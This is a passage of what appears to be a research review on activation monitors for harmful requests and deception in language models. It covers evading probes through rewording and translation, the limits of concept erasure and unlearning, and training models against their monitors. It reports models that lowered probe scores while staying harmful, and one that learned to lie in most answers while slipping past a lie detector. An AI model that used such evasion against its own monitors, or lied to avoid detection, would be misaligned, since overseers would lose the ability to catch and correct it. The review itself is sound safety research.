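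Some detectors also respond to something other than machine authorship. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines text from base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. When Llama-3-8B continued a sentence written by a person, the commercial detector GPTZero gave the base model's text an average probability of 96.7% of being human, compared with 30.3% for the assistant version's text. Xu and colleagues conclude that such detectors mainly pick up traces of assistant training. Those traces and machine authorship appear together in most of the AI text that people submit, much as weapon words and harmful requests appear together in many probe training sets.

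Companies now sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested a freely available one on government news and speeches. At a false positive rate of 5%, four detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the rewritten texts. A general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to multiple-choice answers caught 57% when asked who had produced the text.

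Like algospeak, the rewriting had a drawback for readers. Each of the 11 commercial tools the researchers examined changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. However, many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, and the tools that evaded detectors best were not consistently the least accurate.

### What carries over to activation monitors

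The collapse that Krishna and colleagues observed in detectors of AI-generated text won't necessarily happen to a monitor for harmful requests. The wording is usually the only evidence that a model wrote a text, and a paraphrase can replace all of that evidence while keeping the text useful to the person who wanted it. Harmfulness depends largely on what the request asks for, which a paraphrase has to preserve if the user is to get the same help. A probe that has learned mostly lexical cues lacks this advantage.

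Storing past outputs doesn't transfer well either. A company can compare a paraphrase of its model's output with the stored original, but it has no original to compare when a user rewords a harmful request before sending it.

A developer who checks only AUROC could conclude that rewording had improved a monitor when the monitor was letting more attacks through. Developers should also reword the harmless examples. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into both human and AI texts. When they compared altered AI texts with unaltered human ones, some detectors seemed to improve, but these detectors also flagged up to 98% of the altered human texts. Removing the characters before detection solved the problem, but synonyms can't be reversed this way. The equivalent test for an activation monitor would measure whether slang or translation makes it flag more harmless users as well as miss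 more harmful ones.

### The argument from understood meaning

The main reason to expect activation monitors to withstand rewording is that the model has to infer what the user means, and the monitor takes its input from that computation. If someone uses a euphemism to ask for a weapon and gets a useful answer, a monitor on later layers may therefore have access to the meaning the euphemism conceals.

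Research on idioms supports the first step. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) overwrote activations on the words of an idiom to find where a model retrieves its figurative meaning. The crucial layers were the first few, which combine the words, retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. By the middle layers, where many probes operate, the model may already have replaced the surface meaning with the intended one. But idioms are fixed phrases that occur many times in training text. A user's newly invented code word gets its meaning from the conversation, so the model may work it out in later layers or less reliably.

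A monitor can detect harm in the model's internal representation of what an input means. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models, and 100 labelled examples of each class were enough to locate it. The tests used only English and did not include inputs designed to evade the probe.

The argument is weakest here because a model can understand a request well enough to answer it without representing it as clearly harmful, as the softly worded requests in the first section showed. It could represent the correct chemical, the quantity and the user's goal, and still place the request close to ordinary chemistry questions along the probe's direction.

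*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that models' representations separated true from false statements less well when the researchers changed only superficial features of the statements, such as their format. This happened across several models, datasets and types of probe, even for statements that the models usually judged correctly. Similarly, paraphrasing stopped SAE features for reasoning from activating.

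The most direct evidence is about respelling. David and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Yu and others changed characters in the most harmful words of a request, much as users do on social media. Probe accuracy on four models fell from about 95% to about 80%, but a keyword filter that looked for the exact words would have missed every altered word.

No published test seems to have given a monitor slang or euphemisms and also checked that the model understood them. The softly worded requests come closest, but their wording was indirect rather than coded. A good test would use three versions of each request, one plain, one in established slang and one in a code that the user explains earlier in the conversation. It would count only the cases in which the model's answer was equally useful, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the monitor failed or that the model didn't understand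 the request. It would also include harmless requests in the same slang.

### Translation as a test

Direct tests do exist for translation, which researchers have also used to test SAE features.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text, but only 43.9% in the six with the least, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

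The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction from average activations in the ten common languages. In the less common languages, this direction still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. Strengthening the direction inside the model also restored many of the missing refusals.

But harmful prompts scored lower in the less common languages. A harmful request in Khmer could score above nearly all harmless requests in Khmer and still fall below a threshold set on English. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each class were often enough to find a better threshold for a language. This is practical for translation because a developer can easily tell which language a message is in. A developer has no similarly easy way to identify an English euphemism, and so wouldn't know when to apply a lower threshold.

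The harmless prompts in that study were clearly harmless. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They trained probes on 450 English prompts and tested them on machine translations of the same prompts into nine languages. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was:

| Language | Clearly harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
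|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The French and Mandarin results are good evidence for the argument from understood meaning. Although translation changed nearly every word, the probe ranked the prompts in almost the same order, even among prompts chosen to look alike. The Amharic result is close to chance. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed a similar pattern.

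Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. When Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. The model may understand Telugu less well, which would fit the argument that a monitor keeps working only as long as the model understands the request. Neither study's main measurements settle this, because a model that doesn't refuse a request may still give a useless answer.

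Because each test prompt was a translation of a training prompt, the probe may have recognised particular requests instead of harm in general. The high figures therefore show that the probe can still recognise a request's activations after translation, but not that it would catch unfamiliar requests in French. The study is also small and describes the look-alike prompts inconsistently, calling both halves of the set safe in one place but labelling one half harmful.

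### When a paraphrase changes the model's answer

For some properties, a monitor's score should change with the wording, because the wording changes what the model does. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, studied one such property, whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. They gave four models stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and a hint about which answer the user preferred. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to decide whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

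The monitors were small sets of extra weights that became active only after the model had answered. They could use activations from the whole preceding conversation and predicted the correct label with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98.

Oldfield and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the stories and recorded how the four models answered the paraphrases. In about 13% to 17% of the test examples, depending on the model, the answer without a hint differed between the original and the paraphrase. The researchers used this disagreement to pick out difficult cases, then tested the monitors on those cases in the original wording, with the labels from the original run. The monitors never received the paraphrases in this test, so it doesn't measure how well they withstand rewording.

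Every method did worse on these cases. A simple baseline that used only the model's relative confidence in its two possible answers fell the most, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. Monitors trained on the original activations kept the highest average AUROC for all four models. Rewording probably changes the answer most easily when the model is nearly undecided, and such cases are hard to predict from any evidence. A developer can use the method to find examples that an average score hides, without any labels beyond the model's own answers.

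In a separate comparison, Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested other monitors entirely on the paraphrased conversations, but the monitors still had to predict what the model had done with the original wording. Their AUROC was 0.87 to 0.91. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since the paraphrases had removed details of wording that influenced the original answers. These monitors had also been trained on paraphrases, while a monitor facing a user's deliberate rewording usually would not have been.

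## The difference between hiding information from a probe and removing it

A probe's score can fall for three reasons after a user rewords a request or a developer retrains the model. The property may be gone from the activations. It may still be there in a form that this probe can't detect. Or the probe may never have measured the property at all. Some of Wang and colleagues' probes probably distinguished only questions from instructions, so a low score meant only that the user had written an instruction.

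When a probe's score is low, a developer needs to know whether the information was removed or only hidden. If the model no longer represents a plan to deceive, the low score is good news. But if the model now represents the plan along a different direction in its activations, it is as dangerous as before and the monitor no longer works.

### A signal that changes direction

Suppose each activation has two coordinates, x and y. At first, x is 1 for harmful messages and −1 for harmless ones, while y varies for unrelated reasons. The probe's score is s = x, and its AUROC is 1. Further training then swaps the two coordinates:

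| Message | Before | After | Old probe (s = x) after | New probe (s = y) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Harmless | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

There are four ways to pair a harmful message with a harmless one. The old probe now ranks one pair correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties on two, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe fitted to the new activations has an AUROC of 1. The swap preserved all the information, and later layers can still use it if their weights change to match.

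A signal can also reverse, so that a probe scores below chance. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained linear probes to distinguish text a small model had memorised from paraphrases it hadn't. They then trained the model to make the two look alike along the probe's direction. In the deepest layer, a newly fitted probe put every unfamiliar test sequence in the wrong class. Reversing the probe's answers turns its 0% accuracy into 100%, so an auditor who expects erasure to lower accuracy might mistake a reversed signal for a complete success.

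### A signal in a product

In the next example, neither coordinate reveals anything by itself. A message is harmful when x and y have the same sign:

| Message | (x, y) | Linear probe (s = x + y) | Nonlinear probe (s = xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 |
| Harmless | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Harmless | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The product xy separates the classes perfectly, but every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Ignoring the constant b, which shifts all four scores equally, a linear probe gives the two harmful messages scores of p and −p and the two harmless ones scores of q and −q. If p is larger than q in absolute value, one harmful message scores higher than both harmless ones and the other scores higher than neither. If q is larger, each harmful message scores higher than exactly one harmless message. In both cases, the harmful message scores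 higher in two of the four harmful-harmless pairs. If p and q are equal in absolute value, the total is still two because each tie counts as half.

With a threshold of 1, the linear probe in the table would still catch one of the two harmful messages without a false alarm. Ordinary training would not find this probe's weights, because it minimises average loss, and on these four messages a constant guess has a lower average loss than any linear probe with nonzero weights.

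### What linear erasure guarantees

Concept erasure means editing activations so that classifiers can no longer detect a chosen concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that erasure works against linear classifiers if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Here, "works" means that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate predictions' losses. The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex.

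The proof that equal means are enough starts with any linear predictor and replaces each of its scores with the average score for that message's class. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the average loss. A class's average score is w·m + b, where m is its mean activation. If both classes have the same m, every message gets the same score, so some constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

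Conversely, if the means differ, the best constant guess is not the best linear predictor, because moving its weights slightly along the difference between the means lowers the cross-entropy loss.

LEACE is also the name of the researchers' method for making the means equal. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part along which the class means differ, and then undoes the rescaling. This changes the activations less than any other linear edit that equalises the means. In the swapped example, LEACE sets y to 0 for every message, which leaves nothing to distinguish the classes. In the product example, both means are already (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and the nonlinear probe still works perfectly.

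The guarantee is narrower than "no linear probe can find the information". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it holds only on the data used to fit the eraser, and that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the two classes have equal means. For example, if three harmful messages score 1, 1 and −2 and three harmless ones all score 0, both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.67.

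He and colleagues also found that erasing information across a whole dataset can leave it detectable within subgroups. They used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from numerical representations of X-rays meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. A classifier for detecting tubes in the edited data did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, so the erasure appeared to have worked. But the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a monitor that does no better than chance on traffic as a whole might still separate harmful from harmless requests within one topic or language.

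No comparable guarantee covers nonlinear classifiers in general. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes existing nonlinear methods as offering only limited guarantees. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear classifier while keeping the rest of the activation intact without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

### Attributes that survived erasure

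Researchers had reason to distrust low probe scores well before developers used probes to monitor chatbots. Much of the early work was about fairness, because developers wanted classifiers that could not use a writer's race or gender.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second network, called the adversary, tried to predict a trait of the author from the first network's internal vector, while training pushed the first network to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which was chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. Its accuracy was:

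| Main task and author trait | Without an adversary in training | With an adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment; race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions; race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions; gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions; age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary had reduced the leakage but not eliminated it, and its own accuracy did not show that any remained. One likely reason is that the adversary had to keep up with a network that was still changing, while the new classifier had a fixed target. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) similarly attributes earlier adversaries' failure to detect remaining information mainly to the difficulty of training them.

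Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. Other researchers had tried to remove gender bias from these vectors with two methods that both relied on the direction from "she" to "he". After either method, a probe along that direction would find little or nothing in a word such as "nurse". But "nurse" still lay close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words.

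Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original gender associations of 92.5% of the words for one debiasing method and 85.6% for the other. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly classified 88.9% and 96.5% of 4,000 others, respectively.

One could train a probe, delete its direction, and repeat until no new probe succeeds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that this can destroy the wrong information. A probe for a concept also gives weight to features that are only correlated with it, much as Klein's probes did, so deleting the probe's direction damages those features too. They tested the method on classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing it correctly should not have affected them. On a task about whether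 one sentence contradicts another, repeated deletion eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the concept was correlated with the answer.

Stopping early was also risky, because each deletion mixed the two kinds of features. In an artificial test, a classifier that had ignored sentence length began to depend on it after a few deletions. Kumar and colleagues also proved that two versions of a network can give an adversary the same accuracy even though only one has lost the concept. A probe's accuracy therefore can't prove that the concept was removed, even when the same probe guided the removal.

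### What survives unlearning and fine-tuning

Researchers have found similar results with unlearning, which is further training intended to make a language model lose particular knowledge, such as private facts or instructions for making weapons. Developers usually judge unlearning by the model's answers, which only tests whether the model's output layer still reveals the information. A probe or another method of reading the model's activations may still recover it.

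*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how information can remain in a model's last activation without affecting its output. The output layer turns that activation into one score per token, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 5 and 4. If moving the activation along some direction raises all scores equally, information stored along that direction doesn't change the probabilities.

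To see what unlearned models retained, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each layer of the model. They used 80% of the supposedly forgotten questions for training and tested on the rest. In one case, the unlearned model gave the year of a party as 2004, but a new output layer attached a few layers before the end gave the correct answer, 2005. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had appeared free of it in earlier tests with linear probes.

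Training on most of the forgotten material could teach the new output layer what such answers usually look like. Comparing the model with one that never learned the material helps to rule this out. Rupa and Andy did this with a tiny model that had memorised nine secrets, which they trained to imitate a teacher model that had never seen the secrets. Afterwards, the trained model almost never recited a secret, but a probe for memorised text was still 92.2% accurate on it, compared with 66.1% on the teacher.

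*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that detects knowledge a model has but conceals, for example when a prompt tells it to deceive. After two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, the readout fell to the same level as for facts the model had never known. The paper counts knowledge as erased when no prompt or trigger brings it back, even if a little further training might. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered information after both methods, though with different models and tests. The two results are compatible if the knowledge survives in a form that only a specially trained readout can extract.

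Recovery is stronger evidence when the model itself uses the information again. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a vector to the activations of an unlearned model restored more than half of its lost performance on English questions. The vector came from English questions alone, but it also restored some answers in other languages. The vector is unlikely to have contained all those answers, so it probably gave the model access to knowledge it still had.

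Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 training steps, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after that. In experiments with an artificial grammar, the delay was orders of magnitude longer.

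The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate ten times lower, the behaviour took about ten times as many steps to disappear, while the representations lasted about a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues explain that the training data consistently pushes the model away from the behaviour, while the representations degrade through random drift in the model's parameters, not because training particularly tends to erase what the model no longer uses.

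A model can differ from one that never had the information even if it no longer contains that information. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared image classifiers after unlearning with classifiers retrained from scratch without the unwanted class. On images of that class, two retrained classifiers had an average similarity of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. One unlearned classifier scored only 0.017, but it had also lost most of its accuracy on other classes, so the low figure may reflect general damage. The paper therefore also measured how quickly the classifiers could relearn the class, which tests more directly what information they had kept.

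### Information in use has to stay readable

The surviving information in these experiments was often idle. A monitor mostly needs to detect information that affects what the model does, and such information can't disappear from the activations altogether. As Belrose and colleagues note, a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than its internal states do. In symbols, if Z is the concept and H is everything that one layer passes on,

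I(Z; output) ≤ I(Z; H)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If a model's answers depend on Z, then H must carry information about Z, and some later part of the model must be able to extract it.

H includes the activations of all tokens, but many probes use only one token's, so a monitor can miss information that attention will later collect from elsewhere in the message. Erasing a signal at one layer may not last. When Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction from one layer, the signal there mostly disappeared, but it had partly returned two layers later, and the model still recited the memorised text.

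The later part of the model also doesn't have to be linear. In the product example, two simple neurons are enough to recover the signal:

max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y) − 1

This gives 1 for both harmful messages and −1 for both harmless ones. If the next layer computes this value and adds it to the activation, a linear probe on that layer will work, even though every linear probe one layer earlier did no better than chance. The model might instead use the value immediately in another computation, without ever storing it along a separate direction.

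There is evidence that models use much of their information in linear form. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer to remove information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions had no visible effect. But nothing in these models' training rewarded hiding parts of speech from a probe. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training could get around a linear constraint by encoding a concept entirely nonlinearly.

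They also mention an extreme possibility, that activations could encode a concept cryptographically, so that no feasible classifier could recover it. But if the model uses the concept, its remaining layers must decode it, and a developer with the model's weights has those layers too. Finding the relevant computation could still be very hard.

The constraint protects only the information the model needs, which may not include the label the monitor is meant to detect. The softly worded requests showed that a model can answer a request without representing it as clearly harmful. A capable enough classifier could infer the harm from what the model does represent, such as the substance and the user's goal, but a linear probe might not.

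Algospeak has a similar constraint, since its readers must still understand it. In a model, the later layers have to decode the activations, but training can adjust the encoding and those layers together, so a new encoding can develop without any word list or explanation that an outsider might notice. The developer can inspect every activation, an advantage that Instagram's moderators lacked. After training a model against a probe, the developer can also fit a new probe if there are labelled examples of the behaviour.

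## What happens when a model is trained against its monitor

A developer can use a deception detector to train a model as well as to monitor it. When the detector's score is high, training adjusts the model to lower it. Researchers have tried this with toxic comments, harmful answers, lies and factual errors. Some of the models became more honest, but one learned to lie in 93% of its answers while almost never setting off the detector. The outcome depends partly on how developers use the score in training, because this determines what training can change.

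### Penalties, rewards and labels

Let y be an answer the model writes, h the activations it computes for that answer, and s the probe's score on those activations.

With a **penalty**, the developer adds the monitor's score s to the loss, the quantity that training lowers, and differentiates through the activations h to calculate how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change h, and therefore s. For a linear probe, s falls fastest when h moves in the direction opposite to the probe's weights w. The calculation shows precisely how to adjust the parameters to lower s, and a training step can do this without changing a word of the answer.

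A **reward** carries less information. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, each earns a number, and training makes the answers with high numbers more likely. Suppose an answer earns R(y) for the task, minus λ times the probe's score. The exact gradient of the average reward, which gives the direction of fastest improvement, has two parts:

E[(R(y) − λs) ∇log p(y)] − λE[∇s]

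Here E is the average over the model's answers, p(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The last term, −λE[∇s], changes the activations for a given text, while the rest of the gradient changes which answers the model tends to write. Standard policy gradient methods leave out that term because they treat each reward as a fixed number. They therefore favour text with a high reward, but don't push the activations for a given text towards a lower monitor score.

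When a detector is used to label training data, it helps decide which of two answers is better, and the model then learns from that ranking. The developer can compute the detector's score with the original model, so later changes in the trained model's activations can't affect it. A detector used as a reward has the same protection if it takes its input from a frozen copy of the original model. In both cases, the model can still learn wording that scores low, much as TikTok creators learned which words wouldn't get their videos taken down.

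### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used a penalty. The first section described its result with frozen probes. The full loss was

L = L_probe + βL_KL

where L_probe is the average of max(0, 1 + s) over the tokens of the model's answers. A token that scores 2 costs 3, and a token that scores −1 or lower costs nothing.

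The other term, called a KL anchor, keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks close to the original. It takes a fixed set of harmless exchanges and compares the probabilities p that the original model gives to each possible next token with the trained model's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

If the original model gives two words a 50% chance each and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%, the KL is 0.02. At 90% and 10% it is 0.51, so large changes are penalized much more heavily than small ones. The researchers set β to 4 or 16, depending on the model. The anchor restricts only what the model predicts in harmless exchanges. Training can freely change the activations and the replies to harmful requests, as long as those predictions stay about the same.

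The researchers needed models that would comply with harmful requests. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which was never trained to refuse, and a Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed by abliteration, a procedure that deletes the internal directions a model uses to refuse. They fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. At each of up to 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of each answer.

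With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both models and every type of probe. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved in the direction opposite to w.

This works against a frozen probe but fails against one that the developer refits, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the activation x be 2 for harmful answers and −2 for harmless ones.

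| Stage | Probe | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | s = x | x = 2, penalty 3 | x = −2, penalty 0 |
| Training shifts everything by −3 | s = x | x = −1, penalty 0 | x = −5, penalty 0 |
| Developer refits the probe | s = x + 3 | x = −1, penalty 3 | x = −5, penalty 0 |

The uniform shift removes the penalty only until the probe is updated. After that, the model can permanently lower the loss by writing harmless answers, or by making its activations for harmful and harmless answers hard to tell apart, as linear erasure does. An auditor who checked only the frozen probe's AUROC would miss the failure, because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores and so leaves the AUROC at 1.

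The researchers refitted probes after each change to the model, either continuing from the probe's current weights (an updated probe) or starting from scratch (a retrained probe). Both used the same 1,500 labelled answers throughout, with activations from the current model. During training, these probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so the change in the activations was more than a simple shift.

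An AI judge then scored the models' answers to 40 harmful requests that had played no part in training:

| Model and detector used in training | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

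These figures come from a single training step. Among the steps at which the model kept at least 95% of its performance on knowledge, maths and instruction-following tests, it was the one with the least harmful answers on a separate set of prompts. Refitting the probe clearly matters, but whether the developer updates or retrains it seems to matter less. The better choice for Llama depends on the detector, and 40 requests are too few to confirm a small difference.

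### What the models wrote instead

The penalty trains the model to avoid certain activations, but it doesn't train the model to give good answers. The models trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and mostly wrote something else that scored low on the probes.

When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama replied that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. It answered a request for illegal ways to avoid tax by repeating one sentence, and a request for a strategy for posting fake reviews with a numbered list that ran past 60 but had no items. Some replies only appeared to comply. One was written as a program that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but it called functions that don't exist.

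Disrupted text made up a large share of the replies, especially from Mistral. Nonsense gets a low harmfulness score, just as a sensible refusal does, so part of the improvement comes from models producing nonsense in response to harmful requests. But the models still did about as well on ordinary tests, and they refused no more than 6% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

The models trained with updated probes hardly ever refused, so abliteration had few refusals to remove. It changed their harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76.

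But harmless fine-tuning could accidentally remove the new behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations and scored them with a newer version of the judge. The harmfulness score of the model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary Llama, with its original refusals, barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that probe training had added a small correction to a model that otherwise still complied, and that further training overrode this correction. If so, probe training suppressed a behaviour without removing the ability behind it, as in the unlearning experiments.

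Honesty training had fewer side effects. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, against probes for deception. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked plainly. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent and on topic.

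In one test, the user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and leaked documents. The trained model replied that the animal was real and that no credible evidence suggested otherwise. It also wrongly claimed that the first skeleton had initially been mislabelled as *Diplodocus*. MASK counts the answer as honest because it agrees with the model's belief on the main question, so a higher score doesn't mean every detail is true.

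### Whether a new probe still works

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes, which detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before, so the models had not learned to make harmful answers indistinguishable from harmless ones, or dishonest answers from honest ones. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama before training, and between 0.85 and 0.90 after training against updated probes. For honesty, it went from 0.99 to between 0.98 and 0.99.

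New probes worked just as well on the models trained against frozen probes, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, but those models were still harmful. A high AUROC after training therefore means that probes can still detect the signal, not that the training improved the model.

The main test also used answers from the dataset the researchers had used to fit the original probes, rather than answers the trained model wrote. It shows that the trained model still represents other people's harmful text differently from harmless text. This is encouraging, but a monitor needs to catch the model's own harmful answers, which may look different. On MASK, a new deception probe reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training, so the probe was never good at detecting lies told under pressure.

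It can be hard to tell what a new probe has detected. In one example, the trained Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a harmless recipe, and the researchers scored the recipe token by token with a newly fitted probe. The average score was on the harmless side, but the highest scores were on the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable even though the answer is harmless.

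A less flattering explanation is that this probe learned a lexical cue, like the probes that flagged "How to kill a Python process". The word "bomb" had stayed while its meaning changed from a weapon to a dish, so a probe that responded to meaning alone should have given it a low score. Alternatively, attention may have carried information from the user's request, which was about a weapon, forward to the word in the recipe. Asking the same model for a bath bomb recipe could separate these explanations. If "bomb" scored just as high there, the probe would be responding to the word. Until someone runs such a test, the example doesn't strongly support either explanation.

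In either case, a monitor that averages its scores would pass this recipe, while one that uses the highest score might flag it.

### Scores that rank answers

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared training a model with a penalty and training it on preference labels. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small model without safety training, and had it reply to toxic online comments. Before training, about 23% of its replies were toxic. To produce the labels, they generated five replies to each of 10,000 comments and ranked them by toxicity, using either a text classifier or probes on the model's activations. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic one.

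| What ranked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, probes lost the most accuracy when the model trained on a classifier that never used activations, rather than on probe scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from probe rankings gives the model an incentive to keep the features that probes detect.

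The result is fragile, however. The researchers ran each condition with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. The text classifier also supplied the final toxicity labels, which gave the model trained on its rankings an advantage. That model's remaining toxic replies may have been borderline cases, which would be harder for any probe to separate from nontoxic ones.

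Wehner and Fritz also tested a penalty from a frozen probe while training the model on toxic comments. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, with its AUROC falling from 0.974 to 0.942, but newly fitted probes reached at least 0.957. This is a milder version of the frozen-probe result from ETH Zurich and Tübingen.

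### When lying pays

In those experiments, nothing rewarded the model for being toxic or harmful. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the harder case in which a successful lie earns more reward than the truth. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant about rumours of a problem. The truthful answer reports that the app showed unsuitable content to children, and the false one denies that anything happened.

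Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They simulated a reviewer who scored a truthful answer 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. With these scores, the reviewer preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

If t is the detector's true positive rate, a lie chosen at random earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than 1 only if t is below one third. So a model that ignored the detector when lying would do better by telling the truth, even with a rather poor detector. But when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, it lied in more than 85% of its answers whenever t was below about 0.7, so it must have learned which lies the detector misses.

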